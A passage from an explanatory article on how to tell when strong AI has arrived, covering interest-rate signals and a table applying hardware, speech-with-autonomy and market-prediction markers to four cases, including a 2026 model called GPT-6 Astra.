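Halperin prefers to look at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. He argues that if investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, these rates should rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of growth. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, which he attributes partly to spending on data centres. Roytburg also reports research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average around major model releases. Interest rates are public and hard for any AI company to manipulate, but they respond to much besides AI and reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong.

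### Three markers applied to four cases

Applying the three main markers to the same cases shows where each goes wrong. For this comparison, a system meets the hardware marker if the machine running it can perform 10^15 FLOP/s and has 59 terabytes of memory. It meets the autonomous speech marker if it can hold a live conversation and complete long, varied work without help. It meets the market marker if it earns an excess return over five years that luck cannot plausibly explain.

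The exascale computer can perform at least 10^18 FLOP/s and has ample memory, but it is running no program. The trading program earns an excess return every year on a few ordinary servers and can do nothing else. The text-only research agent is hypothetical. It fits into one terabyte of memory and counts as strong AI because it can do any intellectual work that a person can do by reading and typing, including projects that last months. The leading 2026 model is GPT-6 Astra. Whether it is strong AI is in dispute, but leading models still need supervision, which suggests that it is not.

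| Case | Hardware | Speech with autonomy | Market prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle exascale computer | False alarm: it has the speed and memory but does nothing | Correct: it neither speaks nor works | Correct: it makes no forecasts |
| Specialised trading program | Correct: its servers are too small | Correct: it works alone but cannot converse | False alarm: it beats the market with one narrow skill |
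| Text-only research agent | Miss: it needs far less memory than the threshold | Miss: it has no voice | Miss: human-level ability is not enough to beat the market |
| Leading 2026 model | Undecided: its size is unpublished, and people disagree about whether to count the whole site | Undecided: no published test combines live speech with long work | Undecided: it has no five-year trading record |

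Some of these results depend on details that have nothing to do with intelligence. If the owner of the trading program moved it to the exascale computer, the hardware marker would give a false alarm for it too. Adding a good speech system to the research agent would be enough for the speech-with-autonomy marker, which now misses the agent, to classify it correctly.

The research agent might not meet a composite criterion either. It could not assemble the model Ferrari that Metaculus requires, and it might fall below the median person in perception, one of DeepMind's ten areas. It would fail the Forecasting Research Institute's definition if even one non-physical occupation depended mainly on phone calls.

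Waiting would help settle only some of Astra's undecided results. Researchers could test speech and long work together within months, and OpenAI could publish the model's size at any time. A five-year trading record starting with Astra's release in September 2026 could not be complete before September 2031, and OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times by then.
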